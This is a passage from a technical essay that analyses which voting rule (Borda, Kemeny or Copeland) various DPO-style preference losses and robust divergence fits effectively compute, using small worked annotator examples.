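The correction increases b's lead because undoing flips enlarges b's big margin over c as well as a's small margin over b. This happens even though a has the majority and the correction exists to remove errors.

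The flip correction can also fail to produce a finite fit. It changes c's sum of margins from −1 to −1/(1 − 2ε), but finite scores always give c a sum above −2, because a sum of −2 would mean losing every comparison. The corrected sum reaches −2 at ε = 0.25, and from that rate upward the loss keeps falling as c's score falls, even though some annotators prefer c to a.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels in a film-review task and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that their correction outperformed both plain DPO and smoothing. Their experiments used finite data and language models that can't score each response independently. All three methods rank by Borda in the idealised setting, so a change of voting rule in that setting can't explain the improvement.

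Fitting the exact likelihood of the flipped votes does change the voting rule. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write down this likelihood before introducing their correction. Its predicted share is (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), and label smoothing is an upper bound on the corresponding loss. Because the predicted share stays between ε and 1 − ε, the odd part of the exact loss isn't linear and levels off at −½ log((1 − ε)/ε). For the ten annotators, minimising this loss puts b first when ε is small and a first when ε is above about 0.15. At ε = 0.2, the exact likelihood therefore favours a, while smoothing and the flip correction still favour b, even though all three start from the same assumption about annotators' errors. This group's flip rate can't exceed 0.1, but a developer who set ε in advance might not notice that 0.2 was too high.

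### Losses that only resemble Borda

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) groups DPO and IPO with SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d). *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds several losses from the older literature on classification, including the exponential loss and a truncated squared loss. *Differential Voting* (Zhiyu An, Duaa Nakshbandi and Wan Du, January 2026) classes the hinge, exponential and logistic losses as "Borda-like". But the odd parts of the hinge and exponential losses aren't linear, so the proof doesn't cover them.

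The odd part of the hinge loss is linear only for gaps up to 1. Beyond that, it is half as steep, and the even part, which was flat, begins to rise. For the ten annotators, the hinge loss gives a and b the same score, one point above c. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all separate a from b, so this fit matches none of them.

The exponential loss puts b first in the example, as Borda does, but its odd part becomes steeper as the gap grows, which gives large margins extra influence. Suppose 66 of 100 annotators preferred a to b, while the shares against c stayed at 0.6 for a and 0.9 for b. Borda would then put a first, with a sum of 1.26 to b's 1.24, but the exponential loss would still put b first.

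The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − d)², equals (1 − d)² unless the gap d exceeds 1. The largest gap in the squared-loss fit for the ten annotators is 0.53, so truncation doesn't change the fit and b stays first. With near-unanimous votes and more responses, gaps can exceed 1, and the Borda guarantee then no longer holds.

### Sigmoid loss and the Kemeny rule

The sigmoid loss σ(−d) is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is constant. Its even part is therefore constant and does not penalize large gaps between scores. The odd part falls from ½ to −½ as d increases and is almost flat at both ends, so once a pair is clearly in one order, widening its gap barely changes the loss.

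If all gaps are large, the average loss on a pair is close to the share of annotators whose vote the ranking contradicts. The sum of these shares over all pairs is the number of contradicted votes per annotator, which the Kemeny rule minimises. For the ten annotators, this number is 0.9 for the order a, b, c and 1.1 for b, a, c.

Moderate gaps between scores can't achieve a lower loss than the best clear ranking. To see why, suppose we add independent Gumbel noise to every score and rank the responses by the noisy scores. Response a then comes above b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), so the total sigmoid loss equals the average number of votes per annotator that this random ranking contradicts. An average over rankings can't be lower than the value for the best ranking. As long as the scores are finite, every ranking has some chance of occurring, so the total stays above 0.9 and approaches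 it only as the scores spread out in the order a, b, c.

*Differential Voting* states a related theorem for the Soft Kemeny loss, σ(−d/τ), which steps from 1 to 0 more sharply as τ shrinks. If the scores that minimise the average loss approach a limit without ties as τ goes to zero, that limit gives a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the model can represent if it can't represent a Kemeny ranking. The theorem assumes that a minimum exists for each τ. When the scores are free and unbounded, no minimum exists unless every margin is zero, but the argument with random rankings leads to the same conclusion.

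An and colleagues included this loss in the simulations mentioned earlier, which used five, seven and nine alternatives and gave each alternative its own free score. They generated votes from clear rankings, near ties and cyclic majorities, and measured how often each fit found the Copeland winner and how many pairs it ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry fit. When the votes came from a mixture of hidden groups, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner if there was one, while the Bradley–Terry fit often missed it.

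The Bradley–Terry fit also stayed far from the Kemeny ranking when votes came from a single clear ranking of utilities, which is hard to attribute to the voting rule. If a larger difference in utility means a larger share of votes, as in most such models, the better of two alternatives wins a majority against the other and at least as large a share against every other opponent. Borda and Kemeny must then agree, so a fully optimised Bradley–Terry fit would return the Kemeny ranking if the vote shares were exact and the pairs equally sampled. Sampling noise or incomplete optimisation probably caused the distance. The comparison is more informative for cycles and mixed groups, where the rules differ.

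### Robustness to noise and the symmetric losses

Developers usually choose symmetric losses because they resist random errors. Randomly flipping votes at rate ε multiplies every margin by 1 − 2ε. When E is constant, this rescales the objective without moving its minimum. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* uses this fact to build SymPO, a variant of DPO. It proves that random flips never change which of two sets of scores has the lower loss, even if the flip rate depends on which response is shown first.

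That guarantee applies to the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses, but they don't all compute the same voting rule. The unhinged loss, 1 − d, has a linear odd part. It has no minimum by itself, but with an L2 penalty its scores are exactly B_a/λ, which gives the Borda ranking. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the gap goes from −1 to 1 and is flat outside that range, so with free scores it reaches the Kemeny minimum once neighbouring responses are at least one point apart.

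Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss can be convex only if it is linear, so every symmetric loss that leads to Kemeny is non-convex, and an optimiser may get stuck at a poor ranking. Jiang and colleagues point out that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large set of responses, and using gradient descent on a smooth loss doesn't remove that difficulty.

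SymPO also makes the broader claim that minimising any classification-calibrated loss recovers the true ranking if the majority on every pair agrees with it. A loss is classification-calibrated if the gap that minimises it on a single pair has the same sign as that pair's margin. The logistic loss has this property, and the ten annotators' majorities form the ranking a, b, c, yet the logistic fit puts b first. The claim fails for the logistic loss because each response has only one score, so the gap on each pair can't be set separately. An and colleagues note that the logistic loss matches the majority on one pair but not across many.

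### How a penalty moves the result between Kemeny and Borda

Because the sigmoid loss has no finite minimum, any real training run must stop the scores from growing, for instance with an L2 penalty. The fit then minimises

Σ M_ab σ(r_b − r_a) + (λ/2) Σ r_a²,

where the first sum counts each pair once. The penalty determines who wins among the ten annotators.

| λ | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | First |
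|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.24 | b |
| 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.88 | tie |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.53 | −1.66 | a |

When λ is large, the gaps between scores are all small, and the sigmoid is almost a straight line over that range. The scores are then close to B_a/(4λ), so they give the Borda order. When λ is small, the gaps reach the flat part of the sigmoid. There, b's large margin over c counts for less because b and c are already far apart, and the majority for a over b decides the order.

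We can find the tie exactly by setting r_a = r_b = s and r_c = −2s and requiring the loss to have zero slope in both r_a and r_b. Subtracting one condition from the other gives 0.6σ′(3s) = 0.1, where σ′ is the slope of σ, so s = 0.44. Either condition then gives λ = 0.19. Making the sigmoid steeper has the same effect as weakening the penalty, since a fit with σ(−d/τ) and penalty λ produces the same order as a fit with τ = 1 and penalty λτ².

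Van Rooyen and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough L2 regularisation, the solution for any smooth, decreasing convex loss that tends to zero approaches the solution for the unhinged loss. The hinge-loss solution equals the unhinged one when the penalty is strong enough, which in the example means from λ = 1.6 onwards. The hinge loss ties a and b without a penalty, but puts b first from that point on.

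Stopping training early has a similar effect. If all scores start equal, the slope of the total loss in r_a is O′(0)B_a, because a smooth even part has zero slope at zero. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves the scores in proportion to the Borda sums, even with the sigmoid loss. DPO and its variants start with equal scores because the tuned model starts out identical to the base model. If the tuned model's probabilities can change freely, a SymPO run that stops soon enough ranks the responses by Borda, and only longer training can produce the Kemeny order.

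### Does Soft Copeland compute the Copeland rule?

*Differential Voting* also proposes a loss for the Copeland rule,

−s(d) + (λ/2)d², where s(d) = tanh[k(σ(d/τ) − ½)].

The function s is odd and approaches a step from −1 to 1 as k grows. The first theorem about this loss shows that, for a single pair, the best gap has the sign of the margin. The second shows that, for a fixed set of learned scores, the average of s over a response's opponents tends to its number of wins minus its number of losses. Here a response wins if its learned score is higher than its opponent's, so counting wins and losses returns the ranking already in the scores, whatever rule produced it. The theorem therefore doesn't connect the ranking to the annotators' majorities.

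The loss again splits into an even part, (λ/2)d², and an odd part, −s(d), so the average loss on a pair is (λ/2)d² − M_ab s(d). As k grows, s approaches a step even for small gaps, so the scores can shrink until the penalty is negligible, leaving −Σ M_ab sign(r_a − r_b). Minimising this sum gives the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule chooses. Copeland would need the sign of each margin instead of its size, but the average of a loss over individual votes always contains the size.

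The two rules agree on the ten annotators, so a test requires a case with cycles. Take five responses with these majorities:

- a beats b, c and d, each by a margin of 0.1;
- e beats a by 0.8;
- b, c and d each beat e by 0.1;
- b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 0.1.

Annotators with complete rankings can produce these margins, and 0.8 is the largest lead e can have over a in such rankings, given the other margins. Response a wins three comparisons, b, c and d win two each, and e wins one, so Copeland puts a first. Kemeny never puts a first, because any ranking with a at the top contradicts e's margin of 0.8 over a. Moving a to the bottom removes that disagreement and adds only 0.3 in total for b, c and d. Several rankings tie for the Kemeny optimum, and all of them place e directly above a. Soft Copeland therefore can't put a first as it approaches its limit. It can't with a strong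 penalty either, because the Borda sums are 0.5 for e, 0 for b, c and d, and −0.5 for a.

The simulations couldn't reveal this as long as the votes had a Condorcet winner, since Copeland and Kemeny both rank that winner first. An and colleagues report that Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable and was less reliable near ties. A loss that computes Kemeny could behave the same way. To obtain Copeland itself, a developer can replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues describe.

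### What happens when every margin shrinks

If every margin shrinks by the same factor t, all Borda sums shrink by t, no majority changes sign, and the total margin that each ranking contradicts shrinks by t. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny therefore return the same result. A fitted ranking may change, and this limits which rules a loss can compute.

The argument assumes a smooth, non-negative loss whose even part is smallest at d = 0, curves upward there, and doesn't return to its minimum for large gaps. It also assumes that the odd part, O, has a negative slope −c at zero, so the loss favours the majority.

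1. At t = 0 only the even parts remain, and they are smallest when all scores are equal. Because the loss is never negative, O can't be larger in size than E. A small t therefore can't make a large gap worthwhile, and the best scores stay close together.
2. For small gaps, E(d) is approximately E(0) + ½E″(0)d², and O(d) is approximately −cd. The fit is then almost a least-squares fit.
3. With m responses and scores that add up to zero, the solution is r_a ≈ ctB_a/(mE″(0)). The error in this approximation shrinks faster than t, so for small enough t the scores follow the Borda order wherever the Borda sums differ.

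No loss of this kind can compute Kemeny or Copeland for every group of annotators. For the ten annotators, both rules rank a first however small t is, but the fit ranks b first once t is small enough.

Annotators who answer at random shrink the margins in this way, because on average their votes split evenly on every pair. This can change the winner even under a method designed to withstand random errors. For the ten annotators, the exact likelihood with ε = 0.2 puts a first. Adding three people who choose at random reduces every margin to 10/13 of its former size, which is enough to put b first.

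The theorem does not apply to a symmetric loss without a penalty, because the even part of such a loss is constant. An L2 penalty on the scores brings the problem back, because multiplying the margins by t then has the same effect as dividing λ by t. With the sigmoid loss, λ = 0.1 and the loss averaged over annotators, a leads b by 0.20 among the original ten. Adding 20 people who answer at random raises the effective λ to 0.3, and b then leads a by 0.05. If the loss is summed over annotators rather than averaged, the extra people don't change the result, but random flips among the original ten would still shift it towards Borda.

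A fixed limit on the size of the scores avoids this dependence on noise, because rescaling the margins then rescales the whole objective. But the rule still depends on the limit. A tight limit keeps the scores on the straight part of the sigmoid and gives Borda, while a loose one lets them spread towards the Kemeny ranking.

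## Fitting with density power and gamma divergences

Some recent preference losses borrow older statistical methods for handling mislabelled data. These methods keep the Bradley–Terry model but change the divergence that the fit minimises. A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' shares and the fitted shares, which gives a loss of −log q for each vote to which the model assigns probability q. This loss has no upper limit, so a few votes with fitted probabilities near zero can move the scores a long way.

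Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues introduced density power divergence in 1998, and M. C. Jones and colleagues introduced gamma divergence in 2001. Both replace the logarithm with a power of q. Each has a robustness parameter and reduces to the Kullback–Leibler divergence when that parameter is zero. Each divergence is zero only when the fitted shares equal the observed ones, so if some Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the observed shares exactly, both fits find the same scores as maximum likelihood.

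They can differ when no scores reproduce the shares, as with the ten annotators. In *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, Hung, Jou and Huang (2016) remark that a misspecified model has no true parameter to recover, so the target of the fit depends on the criterion.

### The density power fit

For a pair with share p and fitted share q = σ(d), the density power divergence is, up to a constant,

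q^(1+β) + (1−q)^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)[p q^β + (1−p)(1−q)^β].

Here β is the robustness parameter, not the strength of tuning. Setting p = 1 gives the loss for a single vote:

ℓ(d) = q^(1+β) + (1−q)^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) q^β.

To find the fitted equations, we differentiate the divergence with respect to the gap d. The slope of q is q(1−q), so after division by 1 + β the derivative is

q(1−q)[q^β − (1−q)^β] − p q^β(1−q) + (1−p) q(1−q)^β.

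The terms containing q^β(1−q) combine to q^β(1−q)(q − p), and the terms containing q(1−q)^β combine to q(1−q)^β(q − p). At the minimum, the derivatives for each response a add up to zero over its opponents:

Σ_b W(r_a − r_b)[σ(r_a − r_b) − p_ab] = 0, with W = q^β(1−q) + q(1−q)^β.

*Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026), a paper on lifetime tests of products, gives the equation for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, it reduces to this one.

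At β = 0, W is 1 for every pair, and the equations are those that lead to Borda count. For β between 0 and 3, W is largest at q = ½, so the fit still balances each response's errors but gives less weight to pairs with lopsided fitted probabilities. At β = 1, W is 2q(1−q) and the loss is equivalent to the Brier score, the squared difference between the vote and its fitted probability. At β = 2, W is q(1−q), half its value at β = 1 for every q, so the two settings give identical scores.

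In the example, b leads because of its 0.9 share against c, a lopsided pair, so discounting such pairs should help a. To see whether it helps enough, suppose a and b tie. Then q_ab is 0.5, which is 0.1 too low, and c's two comparisons have the same fitted share. For c's errors to cancel, that share must be 0.75, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these errors is 0.15. Response a is in balance only if

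0.1 W(0.5) = 0.15 W(0.75),

where W is written as a function of q. A tie therefore requires W(0.75)/W(0.5) to be 2/3. The ratio equals 0.25 × 1.5^β + 0.75 × 0.5^β. It starts at 1, falls to about 0.72 near β = 1.5 and then rises again, so it never reaches 2/3. No value of β produces a tie, and b stays first throughout. The loss is not convex, so the fit could in principle jump to a separate minimum with a in front, but the fitted equations have no such solution.

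| β | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Limit as β → ∞ | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0 |

### Fifty annotators, and what happens at large β

A slightly larger majority for a changes the result. Take 50 annotators:

- 30 hold a ≻ b ≻ c;
- 15 hold b ≻ c ≻ a;
- four hold c ≻ b ≻ a;
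- one holds c ≻ a ≻ b.

The shares against c are still 0.6 for a and 0.9 for b, but p_ab is now 0.62. Borda count still puts b first, with a sum of 1.28 to a's 1.22. A tie in the density power fit now requires a weight ratio of 0.8, because the error on a against b is 0.12. The ratio at β = 1 is 0.75, so a comes first, by only 0.02. Fitting with density power divergence can therefore put the Condorcet winner first when Borda count does not. Here it does so only for β between about 0.67 and 2.38, and b wins outside that range.

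Beyond β = 3, the weights push the fit away from a majority rule, even though a larger β makes the fit more robust. For a clear favourite, the term q^β(1−q) then dominates W. This term is largest at q = β/(1+β), which approaches 1 as β grows. At β = 20, a pair with a fitted share of 0.9 counts over 12,000 times as much as an even pair.

The most lopsided pair therefore controls the fit. For the ten annotators, the fit reproduces b's 0.9 share against c almost exactly, so the gap between their scores is about log 9, or 2.20. The fit places a halfway between b and c, which makes the more extreme of a's two fitted shares as moderate as possible. The resulting order is b, a, c, whereas Kemeny's is a, b, c.

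### The gamma fit

Gamma divergence scales the power of q differently. Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, give its contribution from one observation in a form that applies directly to a vote. Up to a constant factor, the fit maximises the average of

q^γ / [q^(1+γ) + (1−q)^(1+γ)]^(γ/(1+γ)).

This equals the fraction q^(1+γ)/[q^(1+γ) + (1−q)^(1+γ)] raised to the power γ/(1+γ). Since q/(1−q) = e^d, the fraction is σ((1+γ)d). The loss for one vote is therefore

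ℓ(d) = −σ((1+γ)d)^(γ/(1+γ)),

which is the objective that Hung and colleagues use for logistic regression, with the sign reversed.

When γ is small, the loss is approximately −1 − γ log σ(d), which is γ times the logistic loss, minus 1. The fit therefore approaches Borda count.

When γ is large, the exponent is close to 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to such a power hardly changes it, so the loss is nearly −σ((1+γ)d), and the two have almost the same total for any scores. This second loss is the sigmoid loss with a constant subtracted and all gaps multiplied by 1+γ, or the Soft Kemeny loss of *Differential Voting* with τ = 1/(1+γ). If there is only one Kemeny ranking, the gamma fit returns it once γ is large enough.

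In between, the fitted equations have the same form as before, with the weight

V = [q(1−q)]^γ / [q^(1+γ) + (1−q)^(1+γ)]^((1+2γ)/(1+γ)).

The ratio V(0.75)/V(0.5) can get arbitrarily close to zero as γ increases. It is 0.77 at γ = 0.5 and 0.54 at γ = 1. At about γ = 0.71 it equals 2/3, the value needed for a tie, and first place changes from b to a. For the 50 annotators, a takes first place at about γ = 0.43.

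| γ | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Limit as γ → ∞ | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0 |

The scores stay finite even in the limit, whereas the sigmoid loss without a penalty pushes them apart indefinitely. The final gaps are log 1.5 between a and b and log 9 between b and c, so the limiting fit matches the annotators' shares for both neighbouring pairs exactly. The only misfit is on a against c, where the fitted share is 0.93 and the annotators' share is 0.6.

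The choice of γ can therefore decide the winner, but statisticians choose it to balance protection against outliers, which increases with γ, against precision on clean data, which decreases. Sugasawa and Yonekura compared three selection methods in simulations with up to 15 per cent outliers, and the average density power parameters ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. On housing data, their own method gave a gamma divergence parameter of 0.16. These values come from continuous measurements and may not suit votes, but at such values both fits keep b first among the ten annotators. Hung and colleagues, who studied yes-or-no labels, searched values of γ between 0.5 and 2.5, a range that includes 0.71, where the winner changes.

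### How an unlikely vote loses its influence

Both divergences resist mislabelled data by reducing the pull of votes that disagree with the fitted scores. Density power divergence multiplies a vote's pull by q^β and subtracts a correction, without which the fit would be biased even on clean data. Gamma divergence uses the weight σ((1+γ)d)^(γ/(1+γ)) and compares the vote with the stretched share σ((1+γ)d), so it needs no separate correction. Hung and colleagues connect the two weights: when both parameters are γ, the gamma weight raised to the power 1 + γ equals the density power weight at scores multiplied by 1 + γ.

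The table shows how hard one vote pulls on the scores, relative to a vote with fitted probability 0.5 under the same method.

| Fitted probability of the vote | Standard | Density power, β = 1 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Under the standard fit, a vote has more influence the less likely it is. With the density power and gamma divergences, a vote's influence eventually falls to zero as the vote becomes less likely, a property statisticians call redescending. This is desirable if the vote was accidental. But the formulas use only the vote's fitted probability, so a sincere vote for an unpopular response loses its influence in the same way.

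Kobayashi (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, proves that within a broad family containing both divergences, only gamma divergence is redescending. The theorem concerns measurements that can lie arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. For these, the correction in density power divergence does not depend on the observation, so it remains even when the observation's weight has gone to zero. A vote has only two possible outcomes, and it becomes extremely unlikely only if the gap is very large. Its pull under density power divergence, including the correction, is (1−q)W, which also goes to zero as q does, so both methods are redescending for votes.

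Hung and colleagues compared the methods on simulated labels, using patient characteristics from a diabetes dataset and four patterns of mislabelling. When mislabelling was severe, the gamma fit predicted the clean labels best, even though the density power fit had its parameter tuned on clean data. They also show that the bias from mislabelling disappears as γ grows if both labels are equally likely to be flipped, even when the flip rate differs between cases. This matches the limit derived above, since the sigmoid loss is symmetric. Every case in these simulations had a correct label, so the results support using the method to handle labelling errors but don't show how well it handles differences of preference.

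### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) applied redescending fits to direct preference optimization in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Their method, Hölder-DPO, is named after a family of divergences that includes density power and a form of gamma divergence. They chose density power because it also let them estimate what fraction of the labels is wrong.

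Their main guarantee is that a flipped vote loses all influence as the model becomes certain of the opposite preference. They prove that plain DPO, identity preference optimization, label smoothing and the flip correction lack this property. The analysis considers a small fraction of flips added to clean data. To extend it to heavy contamination, they assume that the model can reproduce the clean data exactly and that flipped votes have almost no probability under the true scores. Neither assumption fits the ten annotators. No scores reproduce their vote shares, and four of them prefer b to a, so the probability of a vote for b over a is far from negligible.

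The loss for one vote is

ℓ(d) = −(1+γ)q^γ + γq^(1+γ),

where γ plays the part of β in the density power formula. The full density power loss would also contain (1−q)^(1+γ), for the outcome that did not occur. *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach* (2023), for example, sums over every possible answer. Fujisawa and colleagues sum only over the observed votes and list this coarse approximation among their limitations.

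At γ = 1, the approximate loss is (1−q)² − 1, which is again equivalent to the Brier score, so b still comes first among the ten annotators. At the default γ = 2, the approximation changes the voting rule. The loss is then −3q² + 2q³, which is exactly symmetric because adding the loss for the opposite vote gives −1 for every gap. The full density power loss with exponent 2 is not symmetric and keeps b first.

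The default loss leads to Kemeny when scores are free and training has no limit. The argument about random rankings is the same as for the sigmoid loss, except for the noise. If we add to each score the logarithm of an independent gamma-distributed variable with shape 2, a comes above b with probability 3q² − 2q³. The total loss, plus one per vote, is then the average number of votes that the random ranking contradicts.

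Larger values of γ also lead to Kemeny, because a vote receives less credit at any finite gap but the same full credit once the gap is very large. Above γ = 2, however, the loss falls as the gap between two responses widens even if the annotators are evenly split, so training tends to separate tied responses.

In the first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment model decided which of two responses was better, and the researchers flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every noise level. With 40 per cent flipped, they also varied γ:

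| γ | Average reward | Estimated fraction flipped | Precision of detected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

A second test used OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, again with 40 per cent of the training labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model with the dataset's preferred responses. It chose the model's 63.1 per cent of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, 58.0 per cent with DPO and 57.4 per cent with the flip correction. These are good results for random errors. But all preferences in the film-review task came from one underlying score. The three voting rules agree in that case under equal sampling, so a better rule can't explain the gains there.

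The contamination estimate can count sincere disagreement as mislabelling. Suppose the scores of the three responses the ten annotators compared have spread far apart in the order a, b, c. The fitted probability is then close to 1 for the 21 votes that agree with this ranking and close to 0 for the other nine. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.3, which is the fraction of votes that disagree with the Kemeny ranking. The method would flag all nine as mislabelled even if every annotator had answered sincerely.

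On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with no added flips, the estimate was about 0.25. Fujisawa and colleagues interpret this as substantial label noise, and removing the flagged votes improved every method they tested. In many removed examples, both responses gave information a model should have refused to give. Annotators could disagree about such a pair without anyone making a mistake, particularly since the data mix two objectives. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the majority is right and treat departures from it as noise, which they consider reasonable for reducing toxicity but inappropriate for forming opinions or deliberation.

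### Other preference losses

Dr. DPO combines DPO with distributionally robust optimization to handle data that differ somewhat from the training set. Fujisawa and colleagues write its loss as −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(g)^(1/β′), where g is the gap in favour of the chosen response. The logarithm doesn't change which scores are best, so minimising this loss maximises the average of σ(g)^(1/β′). This is the gamma objective with g = (1+γ)d and γ = 1/(β′ − 1), so for β′ above 1, Dr. DPO ranks responses exactly as a gamma fit does. Among the ten annotators, b comes first when β′ is above about 2.4, and a comes first below that. At β′ = 1, the loss is equivalent to the sigmoid loss.

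This equivalence conflicts with the claim by Fujisawa and colleagues that Dr. DPO isn't redescending. Differentiating the loss gives each vote a pull proportional to q^(1/β′)(1−q), which vanishes as q goes to zero.

A similar name can hide the opposite effect. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, build a DPO loss from what they call scaled Basu's power divergence. It is based on the same power function as density power divergence, but they apply it to the odds against a vote, e^(−d), instead of its probability. *BSO* (2026) describes the result as a blend of two older methods for estimating ratios. Repeating the derivation with their parameter λ gives fitted equations of the familiar form, with the weight

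[e^(λd) + e^(−λd) + e^((1+λ)d) + e^(−(1+λ)d)]/4.

For every λ, this weight is 1 for an even pair and grows with the gap. At λ = 1, a pair with a fitted share of 0.75 counts 3.1 times as much as an even one. The influence of unlikely votes grows without limit. b's large margin over c counts for more than it does under Borda, so b stays first. At λ = −0.5, the loss is the exponential loss with the gap halved.

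Kim and colleagues prove that all losses in their wider family have the same optimum if the model has enough capacity to match the odds on every pair. A single score per response can't do that here. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters trained with their method still beat the dataset's preferred responses 57.0 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 48.5 per cent for DPO. Good benchmark results therefore don't require a loss that discounts dissenting votes.

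Two other methods adjust the influence of votes differently. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, ROPO mixes the original loss with a symmetric one based on the sigmoid. The resulting voting rule lies between Borda and Kemeny, depending on the mixture. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each vote by optimising a second objective. The DPO loss alone doesn't determine this method's voting rule, because the weights also depend on the second objective.

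### Why a fixed setting can miss the Condorcet winner

On the ten annotators' votes, fitting with density power divergence doesn't rank the Condorcet winner a first at any β. Fitting with gamma divergence ranks a first once γ is large enough, but how large depends on the votes. Both losses are smooth, and on an evenly split pair both are smallest when the scores are equal. The argument about shrinking margins therefore applies to them, and at any fixed β or γ their rankings follow Borda once the margins are small enough.

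Adding a few people who answer at random can change which response ranks first. At γ = 1, a ranks first among the ten annotators, but b overtakes it once the margins fall below about 81 per cent of their original size. Adding three people who answer at random shrinks the margins to 77 per cent. In the 50-annotator example with β = 1, adding six such people puts b back in first place. In both cases a still beats every other response by majority.

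Hölder-DPO with γ of at least 2 and Dr. DPO with β′ of at most 1 are exceptions in theory, because they lead to the Kemeny ranking, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. But they reach that ranking only as the scores grow without limit, and Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs. Early training follows the Borda sums, so if the margins are small enough, even these methods still rank the Borda winner first after a run of fixed length.

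## Dropping votes: trimmed likelihood and majority labels

Density power and gamma divergences weaken unlikely votes gradually, whereas trimmed likelihood discards them outright. The developer fixes a number h of votes to discard. From N votes, the fit then looks for the scores r and the set S of N − h votes that together maximise

Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser), summed over the votes in S.

For any scores, the best choice of S leaves out the h votes with the lowest fitted probabilities. The method therefore discards the votes that disagree most with its final scores.

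*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) studies trimmed likelihood for a family of models that includes logistic regression. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) applies it to human comparisons.

### How the fit finds the votes to discard

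There are more than 14 million ways to choose nine votes from 30, so trying every set soon becomes impractical. Both papers use an alternating algorithm instead:

1. Start with equal scores.
2. Discard the h votes that are least likely under the current scores.
3. Refit the scores to the remaining votes.
4. Return to step 2 with all the votes available again, and stop when the likelihood barely improves.

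No step lowers the trimmed likelihood, so the algorithm always settles. But as Awasthi and colleagues point out, it may not find the global optimum. It can stop at a local optimum, where changing only the discarded votes or only the fit doesn't raise the likelihood, even though changing both at once would.

They nevertheless prove that the result is close to the true coefficients when few labels are corrupt. In their setting, a logistic model generates the labels, and an adversary who has seen the data then changes a fraction ε of them. For single yes-or-no labels, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most of order ε log(1/ε). No method can do better than order ε, so corruption can always reverse the order of two responses whose true scores are close enough.

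Mandal and colleagues extend this to a model trained on the fitted scores. The reward it loses through corruption grows almost in proportion to ε if ε is small and the comparisons cover every direction in which responses can differ. They are motivated partly by deliberate attacks, but they also count human subjectivity as a source of noise.

Both guarantees assume that some set of true scores generated the uncorrupted votes. No set of scores reproduces the ten annotators' vote shares, so if all ten voted sincerely, the theorems don't determine which response should come first.

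Trimming also appears in current work on DPO. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One of its baselines removes the 5 or 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, so the baseline removes the least likely votes within each batch, rather than across the whole dataset.

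### Why enough trimming gives the Kemeny ranking

Suppose a ranking contradicts k votes and h is at least k. The fit can discard those k votes and spread the scores far apart in the order of the ranking. Every remaining vote then has a fitted probability close to 1, and the log-likelihood approaches zero, its highest possible value.

The converse also holds. If the log-likelihood approaches zero, the winner of every remaining vote must score above the loser, so the ranking contradicts at most h votes. Let k₁ be the number of votes that the Kemeny ranking contradicts and k₂ the number for the runner-up. There are three cases:

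- If h is below k₁, no ranking fits the remaining votes perfectly.
- If h is at least k₁ but below k₂, only the Kemeny ranking does.
- If h is k₂ or more, several rankings fit perfectly, and the likelihood can't choose between them.

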